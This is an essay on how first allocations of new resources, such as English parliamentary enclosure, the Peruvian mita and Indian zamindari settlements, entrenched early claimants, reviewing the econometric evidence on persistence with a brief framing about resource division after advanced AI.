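# How first allocations of new resources entrenched early claimants, and what this suggests for an AI transition

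## What a founding allocation is and how its persistence is measured

A founding allocation is the first assignment of rights over a resource that was unowned, held in common, or taken from earlier holders. Parliament made such allocations when it divided England's common fields into private farms, as did the United States government when it assigned western farmland and, much later, radio frequencies. A person, firm or state that receives these rights is an early claimant. Early claimants often pay little for something that later becomes very valuable, and the allocation can remain in place after everyone who took part in it has died.

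Most owners got what they have from a previous owner, who got it from another. This is called a chain of title, and Open Casebook's *Allocation* points out that the first link cannot be a transfer from a rightful owner. New chains keep starting. Bouckaert's *Original Assignment of Private Property* (1999) distinguishes known things that nobody has yet appropriated, such as wild animals or newly conquered land, from things that nobody thought scarce when the law took shape, such as broadcast frequencies and orbits. "Unowned" here means unowned under a particular legal system. The American West, for example, was unowned under United States law, but not necessarily under the law of the tribes who lived there.

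The first driver to reach a parking space on a public street takes it, and other drivers mostly respect that claim. It lasts an hour or two and makes nobody rich. But if the street fills up and the city issues 50 permanent permits, which holders may sell, to a neighbourhood with 200 drivers, someone has to decide which drivers get them.

### Who wins under each method

The city could give the permits to whoever queues first. This would follow the rule of first possession, under which whoever takes or uses a resource first owns it. Roman law applied the rule to wild animals and abandoned goods. It has a reputation for being egalitarian because anyone can compete, whatever their class or religion, but the winners are usually people who live nearby, hear early and already own the equipment. In *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, the economic historian Libecap (2006)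 counts much of this in the rule's favour, because early users often know the resource best and the prospect of keeping a find encourages people to look for one. Critics reply that luck and connections decide who gets in early.

A ruler or legislature can instead grant the resource to chosen people. Such grants tend to favor soldiers, allies and people willing to pay bribes. According to *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012), grantees on the American frontier often received large tracts as payment for military service, then subdivided and sold them. In the 1790s, several land companies got their tracts by bribing a majority of the Georgia legislature.

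Grandfathering means giving rights under a new system to those who were already using the resource. The city would give its permits to people who already park on the street. This benefits incumbents (present holders, who would lose if someone reassigned the right), and it benefits the heaviest users most where shares are based on past use. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, an economic analysis of markets for carbon, water and fish, shows that firms that expect a future market change how much they extract beforehand, and that the expectation of traditional grandfathering does the most damage. Governments use the method anyway, largely because incumbents can block a reform that ignores them. *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* also defends it on the merits, arguing that fishers who expect to keep the gains will invest more in finding and improving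 the stock than fishers who must buy their rights at auction.

A lottery chooses winners at random, but only from the people the state allows to enter. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) reports that when Georgia raffled off Cherokee land in 1832, the eligible population was adult white men, nearly all of whom took part. The draw was fair among these men, but the Cherokee lost the land.

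An auction gives the resource to the highest bidder. That is often the person who can make the most of it, though bids also depend on how much money bidders have or can borrow. The state collects much of the value, which the early claimant keeps under the other methods. However, an authority must first take control of the resource, then define what it is selling and protect what it has sold. Bouckaert's limiting case is an invention, because the auctioneer would have to invent it before selling it.

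Equal shares give no one an initial advantage, but what happens afterwards depends heavily on whether people may sell. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 essay on how to divide resources in space, cites the privatisation of Russian industry, in which ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few people in control within a decade. Where selling is difficult, the equal shares stay as they are, including those that are the wrong size to be useful.

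Real schemes mix these methods. The Homestead Act of 1862 set the same 160-acre limit for each American family but allocated the land first come, first served.

### Rent, and how a race can destroy it

Early claimants gain rent, the income a resource yields beyond the cost of bringing it into use. People compete for this rent by rushing to the site before it is worth working or by hiring lobbyists. The loss of the resource's value to the costs of this racing and lobbying is called rent dissipation.

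Bouckaert gives the example of a river in a drying region, where anyone may take water and each user spends 10 to do so. With 10 users, each gets a return of 100, for a total profit of 900. Each newcomer lowers everyone's return. Total profit peaks at 2,500 with 50 users, when each gets a return of 60. Newcomers still gain by joining, so they keep coming until there are 90 users, the return has fallen to 10 and the profit is zero.

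A race to own a resource outright can end the same way if the claimants are evenly matched, since each will spend up to the value of the resource. But claimants are rarely evenly matched, and one with much lower costs than the next contender can wait longer, spend less and keep the difference. The winner's heirs may therefore inherit a large fortune if the winner had such an advantage, but should inherit little if the claimants were equals.

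### Five things that can last

Persistence is the share of a founding allocation's effect that remains after a stated time. Suppose surveyors cut one district into 200-acre lots and its neighbour into 100-acre lots, and a century later the average farms differ by 25 acres. Persistence is then 25 percent at 100 years. The figure means nothing until one adds that the effect in question is farm size, because at least five different effects can persist:

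1. The claimant's family fortune: whether the children and grandchildren are richer than those of similar people who received nothing.
2. The size of holdings: whether farms or licences still follow the dimensions of the first division, whoever now owns them.
3. The concentration of ownership: whether a few people hold most of the resource, even if they are a different few.
4. The allocation rule: whether officials and courts still assign and rank rights by the original method.
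5. The exclusion of earlier users: whether the people who used the resource before, or their descendants, still lack access to it.

These come apart in practice, and Georgia has some of the best evidence. Bleakley and Ferrie found that the size of the lots on the surveyors' grid predicted the size of farms almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect disappeared only after 150. Family fortunes went differently. In the 1832 lottery winners received a windfall close to the median level of wealth, yet Bleakley and Ferrie (2013), in *Shocking Behavior*, found that their sons ended up no better off in wealth, income or literacy than the sons of men who had lost. The lines on the map outlasted the luck of the draw. (A windfall of that size is a long way from a grant of half a county, so the result does not settle what happens to very large fortunes.)

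Rules can persist longer than either. Libecap argues that once an allocation rule is in place, people invest and build communities around it, and many then have a stake in keeping it. Some people can also benefit from having no formal rule. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* describes oil producers and fishers whose low costs let them earn rents under open access. They resist reform, and the people who would gain from it cannot offer them enough to accept it.

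Each historical case, from enclosure to satellite orbits, therefore needs checking against all five items. Even if a study finds no trace of an allocation in family wealth, its effects may persist elsewhere.

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all hold the same amount) to 1 (one holder has everything). If one villager in ten owns half the land and the other nine split the rest equally, the coefficient is 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if the big landowner and a smallholder swapped holdings, so it cannot replace a measure of how each family's fortunes change.

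Showing that a founding allocation caused later concentration is harder than showing that the concentration exists. Early claimants tend to be energetic, well connected or already rich, and their children might have prospered without the land. Researchers get around this with natural experiments, in which a historical accident assigned people or places to different treatments almost at random, so they can attribute later differences to the treatment. The 1832 lottery qualifies because winning had nothing to do with a man's abilities or connections, but most founding allocations offer no comparable experiment.

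### What trade can and cannot undo

One might expect a bad first allocation to correct itself, because owners can sell. The economist Ronald Coase, who gave this argument its standard form, came to it while studying how the United States assigned radio frequencies (Medema 2024, *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*). Under the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, resources reach their best use whoever owns them first, though who is rich still depends on the first allocation.

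Suppose Ann could earn $100 a year after costs from farming an unowned field, and Ben could earn $60. If the state gives the field to Ann, she farms it and keeps the $100, since Ben could never offer her enough to give it up. If the state gives it to Ben, Ann can rent it from him for, say, $80 a year. Ben accepts because he would earn only $60 by farming it himself, and Ann keeps $20. Ann farms the field and the harvest is the same in both cases, but Ben receives nothing in the first and $80 a year in the second. Bargaining doesn't close that gap, so Ann's great-grandchildren could still be paying rent to Ben's even if the field had always been put to its best use.

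*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) describes a farmer and a cattle-raiser whose steers stray into the farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same herd under both rules. What changes is how much money each man has. Coase wrote that one such payment would "merely alter the distribution of income and wealth" between them, but that distribution is most of what a study of entrenchment examines.

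Trade leads to efficient use only if the gains from a deal exceed the cost of making it. If Ann and Ben must spend $50 a year on lawyers and surveyors for a deal that gains them only $40 between them, they will not make it, and Ben will keep the field, which yields $60. In Georgia, trade took a century and a half to erase the surveyors' grid from farm sizes, which suggests how slow the correction can be.

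Several of the versions of the theorem collected in *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) set another condition, that what people will pay for a right does not depend on how rich they are. This is a strong assumption for land in a society where land is most of what anyone owns, because people who lost their land and received no money for it cannot afford to bid for it.

A sale can also hide who gained. Medema and Zerbe point out that the price of land immediately reflects a new right over it. If Ann received her field free and the interest rate is 5 percent, she can sell it for about $2,000. The buyer then earns 5 percent, the same as on any other investment. Ann has the whole founding gain in cash, and a researcher who looked only at present owners would miss it.

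### Why the question arises for AI

Advanced AI may quickly make new resources valuable, and some writers expect the first division of those resources to last. The AI researcher Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, grants that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today, but thinks the distribution shortly after human-level AI may have very long-lasting consequences. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient AI investors in control of most resources, including galaxies. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that present property rights would survive such a transition, because nobody has given a solid argument for it.

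## Parliamentary enclosure in England

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes still farmed under a system that mixed private ownership with shared use. (A parish was the basic unit of local administration, usually a village and the land around it.) The ploughland typically lay in three huge open fields, and each farmer owned strips scattered across all of them. The strips were private property, but after the harvest villagers with grazing rights could graze their animals on all of them. The commons, beyond the fields, were mostly meadow, marsh and rough pasture. Villagers grazed livestock there, cut turf for fuel, gathered furze and bracken, and dug clay and sand for building. Such a right might belong to a particular farm or cottage, or rest only on long habit.

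Enclosure gathered each owner's strips into a compact block, extinguished the common rights and divided the commons into private property. Consolidating the strips mostly rearranged land among existing owners, but dividing the commons was a first allocation and was more contentious.

Villages had been enclosing land by agreement since the Middle Ages, often piece by piece. Enclosing a whole parish this way, though, required every landowner's consent. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the economist James Robinson writes that landowners often refused because people who used the commons expected a division to favour those with stronger legal claims. Parliament could override a minority's objections by passing an Act for a single parish, and from the 1750s this became the usual method. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* counts more than 5,200 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, covering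 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England.

### From petition to award

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the procedure in detail because its statistics depend on it. The landowners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting, and posted their petition on the church door for three summer Sundays. They then sent the petition to Parliament with a list of every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, objected or was indifferent.

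Parliament measured support for an enclosure by the value of the land each owner held, not by the number of owners. It usually required the consent of the owners of three quarters of the land by value, though some accounts put the usual threshold at four fifths. Parliament enclosed some parishes with less than three quarters in favour, and no official figure existed until a general Act of 1836 set it at two thirds. *The processes of parliamentary enclosure*, a guide to enclosure records in Berkshire, puts the legal minimum at a simple majority by value.

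A committee of MPs, mostly from the county concerned and its neighbours, checked the bill against Parliament's standing orders and heard anyone who petitioned against it. About a fifth of bills failed, often because they broke one of these orders. A successful bill became an Act. The National Archives' *How to look for... Enclosure Acts, awards and maps* explains that the Act named commissioners to divide the land. There were usually three, with a surveyor. They invited claims, put them on public display, heard objections, and issued an award, a legal document that fixed the position, size and owner of every new plot. The whole process could take from one to ten years. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners took a little over three years from their first meeting to the award.

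The landowners paid for all of it, including the lawyer, the survey, the new roads and the fences, in proportion to what they held.

### Where small owners and cottagers lost

The average parish in the land records of the 1830s had 41 landowners. When votes were weighted by the value of each owner's land, two or three large landowners could outvote all the others, and villagers who used the commons but owned no land had no vote.

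Poorer villagers probably lost more in the hearing of claims than in the vote. Commissioners compensated rights that had a basis in law, and a family whose only claim was that it had always cut turf on the marsh had no such basis to show. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, the commissioners rejected 12 to 15 percent of the claims on the commons. Rights to turf and furze ended there, typically without compensation. Critics who describe AI companies' collection of online text as enclosure have this uncompensated loss in mind. At Croston in Lancashire, two families who were lords of the manor received almost 600 of the 800 acres of a common that other villagers also had rights to use.

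Cottagers who could prove a right to graze a cow received some land, though often not enough to keep the cow. In Burton Latimer, Northamptonshire, the householders and cottagers received about 73 acres in exchange for their rights over 800 acres of grazing. Few such allotments exceeded an acre. One commissioner told the agricultural writer Arthur Young that people ended up selling both the cow and the land to a richer farmer.

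Compensating tithe owners shrank the small owners' share further. A tithe was the right to a tenth of a parish's farm output. Tithes had originally supported the church, but by this time they usually belonged to private individuals. At enclosure, tithe owners often received land in exchange for giving up their tithes, about 20 percent of the land in Buckinghamshire and 17.4 percent in Warwickshire. The historian Michael Turner thought this was almost certainly more than the tithes had been worth. The other landowners also had to pay to fence the tithe owners' new fields.

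Turner put the average cost of enclosing at no less than £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed about £240, nearly five times the annual income of such a farm, before the first improved harvest. Farmers who could borrow might have repaid the debt from later gains, but many smallholders could not borrow and sold their land. Of 133 Warwickshire awards, 55 record land sales while the enclosure was still under way, and 34 show the main estate owner buying land. At Croston, the number of farmers with less than five acres fell from 68 to 40.

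Small owners lost out under rules that the commissioners generally followed strictly, and most historians now find little corruption in the process.

### What the new estimates found

The effect of enclosure on a parish is hard to measure because the parishes that petitioned Parliament were not typical. Many of the others had already enclosed much of their land by agreement, so they already had some of the higher yields and inequality. In a simple comparison, wheat yields around 1836 were only 3 percent higher in parishes that enclosed by Act than in other parishes, and the Gini coefficient of land value was about 0.04 higher.

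Heldring and colleagues use a record of all 5,383 enclosure acts. They take wheat yields and land values from surveys that officials made when Parliament replaced tithes with money payments after 1836. These surveys cover fewer places, with wheat yields for 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by Act, and land values for 4,446. Many of the missing parishes are in the Midlands, where enclosure had often abolished the tithe already.

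To get around the selection problem, they use an instrument, something that changed a parish's chance of enclosing but should not have affected its farms in any other way. For each parish, they calculate the share of enclosure petitions that succeeded among the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish itself. Neighbouring parishes faced roughly the same MPs, and some committees were stricter than others. If strictness was unrelated to local soil or farmers, parishes under strict and lenient committees are comparable, and enclosure can explain the difference between them.

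Using this method, Heldring and colleagues find that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent and the Gini coefficient by 22 points. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022) gives the rise in inequality as 30 percent, which is the same 22 points as a share of the sample mean of 0.74. The margins of error are wide. The paper's most cautious standard errors imply ranges of roughly 8 to 82 percent for yields and 2 to 42 points for the Gini.

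Adding the estimated 22-point increase in the Gini to its mean gives 0.96, which is close to one person owning all the land. If the estimate is right, the parishes behind it must have started out much more equal than average. The Gini also includes tenants who owned no land but leaves out labourers who neither owned nor rented any, so a cottager who sold up and moved away drops out of the calculation.

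### Why the average effect is smaller

The 45 percent applies only to parishes where Parliamentary enclosure depended on how strict the committee was. A parish that had already enclosed most of its land would not have petitioned under any committee, and had less left to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimate that yields after a Parliamentary enclosure would have been about the same everywhere, but that parishes reluctant to petition already had high yields without one, so they would have gained less.

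The average effect across all parishes is therefore much smaller. The paper's introduction puts it 75 to 78 percent below the headline estimate, which would make the average gain in yields about 11 percent. In the appendix, however, these percentages are the share of the gap between the simple comparison and the headline estimate that comes from studying different groups of parishes. That share is 75 percent for yields, where the two estimates are 3 and 45 percent, and 78 percent for inequality. On this definition, the average gain in yields is closer to 14 percent. For the Gini, the two readings imply an average rise of about 5 or 8 points. All of these figures rest partly on extrapolation, because the data contain little information about the most reluctant parishes.

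The estimates have also changed between versions. In a draft with the same title, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) built their instrument from how often enclosure bills passed over the careers of a parish's own MPs. They found a gain of about five bushels an acre, or a quarter of the mean yield, and a 10-point rise in the Gini. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) used nearby parishes instead and arrived at the present estimates of 45 percent and 22 points. That version gave the 75 to 78 percent as a share of the gap, but Heldring and colleagues' January 2023 revision changed the wording. The new instrument may well be better, but the estimated effect on inequality more than doubled after the change, which is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

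The economic historian William Summerhill questioned the new instrument too. His *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)* pointed out that it is built from nearby places, which tend to resemble each other, and that the usual corrections for this can leave the margins of error too small. The 2024 version includes a relevant test that drops the nearest parishes from the calculation. The result for yields survives the removal of about 100 of the 350 parishes, then falls to zero. Heldring and colleagues find this reassuring, and it partly is, because committees were local and distant parishes should be less informative about them. But an unmeasured regional difference in farming could produce the same pattern.

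### Efficiency or redistribution

The argument over enclosure is at least 250 years old. Young and other "improvers" thought it greatly raised output. In Cambridgeshire he found two neighbouring parishes with the same soil, where the enclosed one grew 24 bushels of wheat an acre and the other grew 16. Karl Marx saw the Acts as decrees by which landowners granted themselves the people's land, creating a landless class for the factories to employ. J. L. and Barbara Hammond supported much of Marx's case in *The Village Labourer, 1760-1832* (1911), with what they presented as the first full analysis of the enclosure procedure. In a later preface, they acknowledged the criticism that they had left out the extra food enclosure produced and exaggerated the hardship it caused.

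In later research, J. M. Neeson found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. The economist Robert Allen compared 231 farms that Young had visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes, even though rents had risen. On this view, enclosure mainly redistributed income, because landlords' extra rent had to come from someone else's income if farms were no more productive. Sceptics doubt the sample because nobody knows how Young picked the farms, and the only clue is that he met the farmers at York races.

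Heldring and colleagues agree with the improvers that enclosure raised output and with Marx that it increased inequality. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also reproduced Allen's finding of no effect on yields in the Midlands, the region he studied, so part of the old disagreement came from people studying different parts of England.

The new work does not settle how much of the landlords' gain was new wealth. Yield measures wheat per acre without subtracting the extra labour, manure and investment used to grow it. Heldring and colleagues also track the rents of individual plots owned by charities, and find that enclosure raised these rents by about 25 percent. A standard method multiplies this by land's share of national income, around 30 percent, which gives a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. Heldring and colleagues prefer the yield estimates because they include farmers'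 responses to enclosure, such as new crops and techniques. That is a fair reason to use yields to measure how much food enclosure produced, but Allen was asking about gains after costs.

Higher rents alone do not seem to explain why owners accepted the cost of enclosure. Heldring and colleagues argue that owners would not have paid so much unless they expected a large gain. But rents on the charity plots averaged about £1 an acre, so a 25 percent rise was worth about a quarter of a pound a year, and an owner who had spent £12 an acre would have waited 48 years to recover it. The charity plots may not be typical, or the large owners may have profited in ways that rent per acre does not measure, above all by acquiring pieces of the commons and buying out their neighbours.

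The 1851 census partly supports Marx's claim that enclosure sent people into factories. People who left enclosed parishes were more likely than other migrants to go to the industrial north, mainly because enclosed parishes tended to be closer to it, but they were no more likely to work in manufacturing. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) found that most labourers in ten villages in the south and east Midlands had no common rights before enclosure. Those labourers cannot have become dependent on wages by losing such rights, so in these villages, at least, the losers were a narrower group than Marx supposed.

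### What lasted after the 1830s

The estimates for yields and inequality describe parishes in the 1830s, some only a few years after their enclosure award. They do not measure whether any of the five effects has persisted to the present. The charity rent data extend later, and show an effect of about 28 percent one decade after enclosure but only 9 percent after four decades, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heldring and colleagues attribute the decline to the comparison plots being enclosed as well.

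The allocation rule has lasted best. By about 1900, almost all land in England was privately owned in consolidated holdings, and the open-field system had almost disappeared. Enclosure awards still serve as legal proof of historical ownership and boundaries.

Enclosure's effect on the concentration of ownership is harder to trace. The government's Return of Owners of Land of 1873, the first national survey of its kind since the Middle Ages, showed that a few thousand people owned more than half of England and Wales. The Return does not show how much of this concentration resulted from enclosure, and because it lists owners by county rather than by parish, it cannot simply extend the estimates for the 1830s. Many great estates were also older than the Acts. A parish with one dominant owner could enclose by agreement and had little need of Parliament, so some of the most concentrated land in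 1873 had never been enclosed by Act.

From the 1870s, several pressures led to the break-up of large estates. Cheap imported grain cut farm prices and then rents, so land became a poor investment for families who lived on rent. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 and later raised it steeply, and heirs often sold land to pay it. After the First World War, owners sold much more land, often to their tenants. These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. They also affected large estates regardless of how the owners had acquired them, so the break-up does not show how long the advantage from enclosure itself would have lasted. Sales to tenants made ownership less concentrated but did not necessarily change the size of farms.

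Present-day land ownership is difficult to study because owners have generally had to register land only when it changes hands. Land that one family or institution has held for generations is therefore the most likely to be missing from the register, and it is also the most important land for a study of persistence.

The exclusion of earlier users has eased a little. UK Parliament notes that later laws steadily improved the position of tenant farmers, and that popular interest in the countryside led to new rights of access in the twentieth century. These rights let the public walk on some private land but did not restore the right to graze livestock there.

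## Colonial land grants in Spanish America, India and Australia

Enclosure mostly redistributed land among people who already lived in the same parish. Colonial governments instead allocated rights over conquered territory, usually to newcomers or to local allies who collected revenue for them. Those rights did not always include land. In Spanish America, for example, conquerors received a claim on other people's labour. In India, the British turned some tax collectors into landowners. In Australia, graziers took pasture without permission and got the law changed afterwards.

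Most research on these grants compares districts instead of families, to see whether districts that had one kind of grant are richer or more unequal today than similar districts that had another. These differences can remain long after the last holders have lost their grants.

### The encomienda was not a title to land

An encomienda gave a Spaniard, the encomendero, authority over the indigenous people of a particular area. They owed him a yearly tribute in money, labour and goods in return for protection and instruction in the Catholic faith, according to LSE International Development's *Re-Thinking Development Over the Long Run*. He did not own their fields, so he lost his income if they died or fled.

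The tribute could be lucrative. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) uses 1572 tax records for a group of districts in southern Peru, where encomenderos received about 62 percent of the tribute on average. Priests, Spanish justices and indigenous mayors shared the rest. But rivalries between encomenderos had set off civil wars after the conquest, and the Crown began to dismantle the system in Peru in the 1570s.

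Encomiendas lasted longer in parts of Colombia, where some survived for centuries. Burgos Gallego (2022), in *La sucesión de encomiendas en la provincia de Páez, siglo XVIII*, traces how encomiendas in Páez passed from one holder to the next, together with the people attached to them, and finds that this strengthened the standing of certain families and their relatives by marriage. This evidence about family fortunes covers only the colonial period.

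Large landed estates had a separate origin. A hacienda was a rural estate with workers living on it permanently, and its owner held title to the land. Crown land sales from the 1630s to the 1650s did much to create haciendas in southern Peru.

### The mita boundary in Peru

The location of these estates depended partly on a forced-labour draft called the mita. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government required more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or in the mines at Huancavelica, which produced the mercury needed to extract the silver. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages well below what they needed to live on. By 1689, the ratio of men to women was 22 percent lower in the districts that supplied conscripts.

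The Crown saw hacienda owners as competitors for labour because they did not want to give up their workers for a year at a time. It also wanted villages to keep their fields, because the crops made up for the conscripts' low pay. It therefore restricted haciendas in mita districts and supported communal landholding there. Few large estates existed when the mita began, so this policy influenced who first received title under Spanish rule.

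Dell compares districts on either side of one stretch of the mita boundary, all within 50 kilometres of it. Officials chose the mita districts by their distance from the mines and their elevation. Along this stretch, the two sides have similar terrain and the same ethnic mix, and tax and population records from just before the mita show no significant difference between them. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a jump in outcomes there should be the effect of the mita.

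Landholding changes sharply at the mita boundary. Dell estimates that the mita reduced the number of haciendas in a district by about 11 in 1689, when the average mita district had only one. Around 1845, the share of the tribute-paying rural population living on haciendas was about 20 percentage points lower in mita districts, and in 1940 the share of the whole rural population living on them was about 12 points lower. At face value, a little under 60 percent of the 1845 gap remained after 95 years. This figure is rough, because the 1845 and 1940 data cover different populations and one of Dell's three main methods puts the 1940 gap at only 7 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Both gaps measure how many people lived on large estates, which is close to the concentration of ownership.

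Living standards also differ, and perhaps surprisingly they are lower in the former mita districts, where colonial estates had been rare. Household consumption there was about 25 percent lower in 2001. Stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. The consumption estimate is based on about 1,000 households in 52 districts and is not statistically distinguishable from zero under the most flexible of the three methods. The stunting estimate is based on much more data, the heights of about 100,000 schoolchildren in 185 districts.

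### Estates as protection from something worse

Around the mita boundary, the districts with large estates ended up better off, although the economists Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff had argued that unequal landholding held Latin America back. They reasoned that societies dominated by a small elite invested too little in schools, roads and other public goods.

Dell's explanation is that hacienda owners protected people from the colonial state, without particularly meaning to help them. Owners kept their workers out of the mines because they wanted the labour themselves. Their land titles were secure from the seventeenth century, so they could expect to profit from improvements to the district, and they had the political connections to get those improvements made. In the twentieth century they lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use.

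Mita villages had no such security. In 1821 Peru abolished communal landholding but did not give peasants titles they could enforce. When land values rose later in the century, aspiring landowners used a court procedure to claim fields as "abandoned" when peasants were still farming them. Others stole livestock or beat people until they signed bills of sale. These seizures were another founding allocation made at the expense of earlier holders, and they seem to have been especially coercive in the former mita districts. Peasant rebellions spread through those districts in the 1910s and 1920s.

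Only 18 percent of mita districts are accessible by paved road today, compared with 40 percent of the others. Farmers in mita districts are also less likely to sell any of their crops. Dell finds some evidence of an education gap in 1876 and 1940 but little today.

The link between estates and better roads is a hypothesis, as Dell acknowledges, and the direct evidence for it is weak. Outside the mita area, a district with twice as many haciendas per person in 1689 had consumption only about 2.5 percent higher in 2001, and the margin of error just includes zero. The mita also took men from their villages for nearly 240 years, and a comparison across the boundary cannot separate the damage this did from the effect of having few estates.

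Dell found that people under large landowners did better than neighbours who had faced forced labour and then insecure title. This does not show that concentrated ownership is good for poor people in general. Secure small farms might have been better than either arrangement, but Dell argues that they were never a realistic alternative in colonial Peru.

### What Peru's land reform changed

In 1969 the Peruvian government ordered the haciendas to be completely dissolved. It removed the owners and, in the early 1970s, transferred their land to collective enterprises owned jointly by farm workers and neighbouring indigenous communities. The collectives had failed by the end of the decade, and many split their land among individuals.

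The reform reversed the old pattern of ownership. By 1994, 20 percent of household heads on the non-mita side of the boundary had received their land through it, compared with 9 percent on the mita side, because the non-mita side had more big properties to divide. Land became more equally distributed in the districts where the haciendas had been. By Dell's three estimates, the Gini coefficient for land was 8 to 12 points higher in the former mita districts, though the lowest estimate is not statistically significant. Once a government was willing to take the land, it ended within roughly ten years a concentration of ownership that had lasted about three centuries.

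The gap in living standards was still present in Dell's consumption data, which come from three decades after the reform. *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023) finds that the gap stayed near 30 percent between 2001 and 2019. Peru's economy grew rapidly during this period, so the gap widened in money terms.

Agüero and Campanario estimate that government cash payments to poor families and pensioners narrowed the income gap from 34.4 percent to 28.7 percent. They also find no significant income gap among households whose head was born in the 1990s. That could be the start of convergence, but those household heads were still under 30 in 2019, and differences in earnings may not have fully emerged by that age.

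Not every study finds lasting harm. Agüero and Campanario cite Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2022), who compared colonial resettlements that had to supply forced labour for the mines, under the mita, with others that did not. Literacy did not differ between the two groups in 1876 or 2007, and indigenous people owned a larger share of the land in the mita settlements in the late colonial period and afterwards. The mita may therefore have helped indigenous communities, the earlier users of the land, to keep it.

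### Encomiendas and local government in Colombia

Colombia offers a more direct test of the encomienda, because the Crown granted encomiendas in some places and not in others. *Encomienda, the colonial state, and long-run development in Colombia* (Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez, 2026) compares municipalities that had encomiendas in 1560 with those that did not. The municipalities that had them are richer today, with better education, lower infant mortality and less poverty, but they are also more unequal.

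One objection is that Spaniards chose the most promising places. Faguet and colleagues therefore estimate each municipality's population before the conquest and use the terrain to reconstruct the conquerors' easiest route through the country. Being near such a route could affect who received an encomienda without itself making a place prosperous, although easy routes can also help trade.

Their explanation is that encomenderos founded local governments for their own purposes, and these later raised money for public investment that benefited other people. Using records from 1794, Faguet and colleagues conclude that these early institutions account for most of the link between the encomiendas and present-day prosperity. Places without encomiendas often had no local state for centuries. An earlier version of the paper, Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez (2024), put the delay at three to four centuries.

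The study measures how places fared, so it does not show that the people who paid the tribute benefited. The encomienda killed many of them and drove others away, and today's residents of a prosperous municipality may not be their descendants. The study's finding on inequality comes closest to one of the five kinds of persistence, the concentration of ownership, but the study does not track the encomenderos' families or their property.

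### How tax collectors became landlords in India

The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain until 1858, depended on taxing land. In Bengal, zamindars had long collected land tax from cultivators for earlier rulers. Under the Permanent Settlement of 1793, the Company recognised the zamindars as owners of the land and permanently fixed the tax they owed. Cultivators, many of whom had customary rights to their fields, became the zamindars' tenants.

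Because the tax was fixed, zamindars kept all of any later increase in rents. Suppose a zamindar collected 100 rupees a year from his tenants, owed 90 and kept 10. If rents doubled, he would still owe 90 and would keep 110. But the Company auctioned the estates of zamindars who fell behind on their payments. Many early recipients lost their land this way, though the system continued under new owners.

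The British did not use zamindars everywhere. In much of the south and west, they taxed individual cultivators and recognised their rights to the land. In parts of the north, they made whole villages jointly responsible for the tax. In *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared districts that had been under landlords with districts that had not.

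Banerjee and Iyer found that farm yields after India's independence were about 16 percent higher in the non-landlord districts, and wheat yields about 23 percent higher. These districts also invested more in irrigation, fertiliser, schools and health. To check that the British had not put landlords in worse places, Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest. Officials had turned against landlords by the 1820s, then favoured them again after the rebellion of 1857. Districts the British took over between 1820 and 1856 were therefore more likely to get a non-landlord system, for reasons that had little to do with their soil. The gap remained under this test.

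Indian states abolished the zamindari system, and with it the landlords' legal rights, in the 1950s. Yet the yield gap was widest after the mid-1960s, when new seeds, fertiliser and public investment were transforming Indian farming. The old legal difference still predicted which districts would take advantage of these changes.

According to Sadeghian's summary in *The 19th Century 'Squattocracy' and Contemporary Inequality* (2016), Banerjee and Iyer argue that landlord rule left hostility between classes, which made it harder for people to act together to obtain public goods. This is plausible, but hostility is much harder to measure than wheat yields, and one cannot tell from the yields what caused them.

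The main challenge comes from a 2013 re-examination by Vegard Iversen, Richard Palmer-Jones and Kunal Sen, who argued that Banerjee and Iyer had misclassified the Central Provinces, a large region in the middle of the country, as ordinary landlord territory. When they corrected this, the difference in farm performance did not hold up. The Indian evidence is therefore weaker than the 23 percent figure suggests, at least for agriculture.

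Neither side in this dispute measured any of the five kinds of persistence directly. Yields and schools show how well a district has done, but a zamindar's grandchildren could be rich or poor whether or not their district did well. Abolition generally came with compensation and let zamindars keep some land, so losing their legal rights did not necessarily end their wealth.

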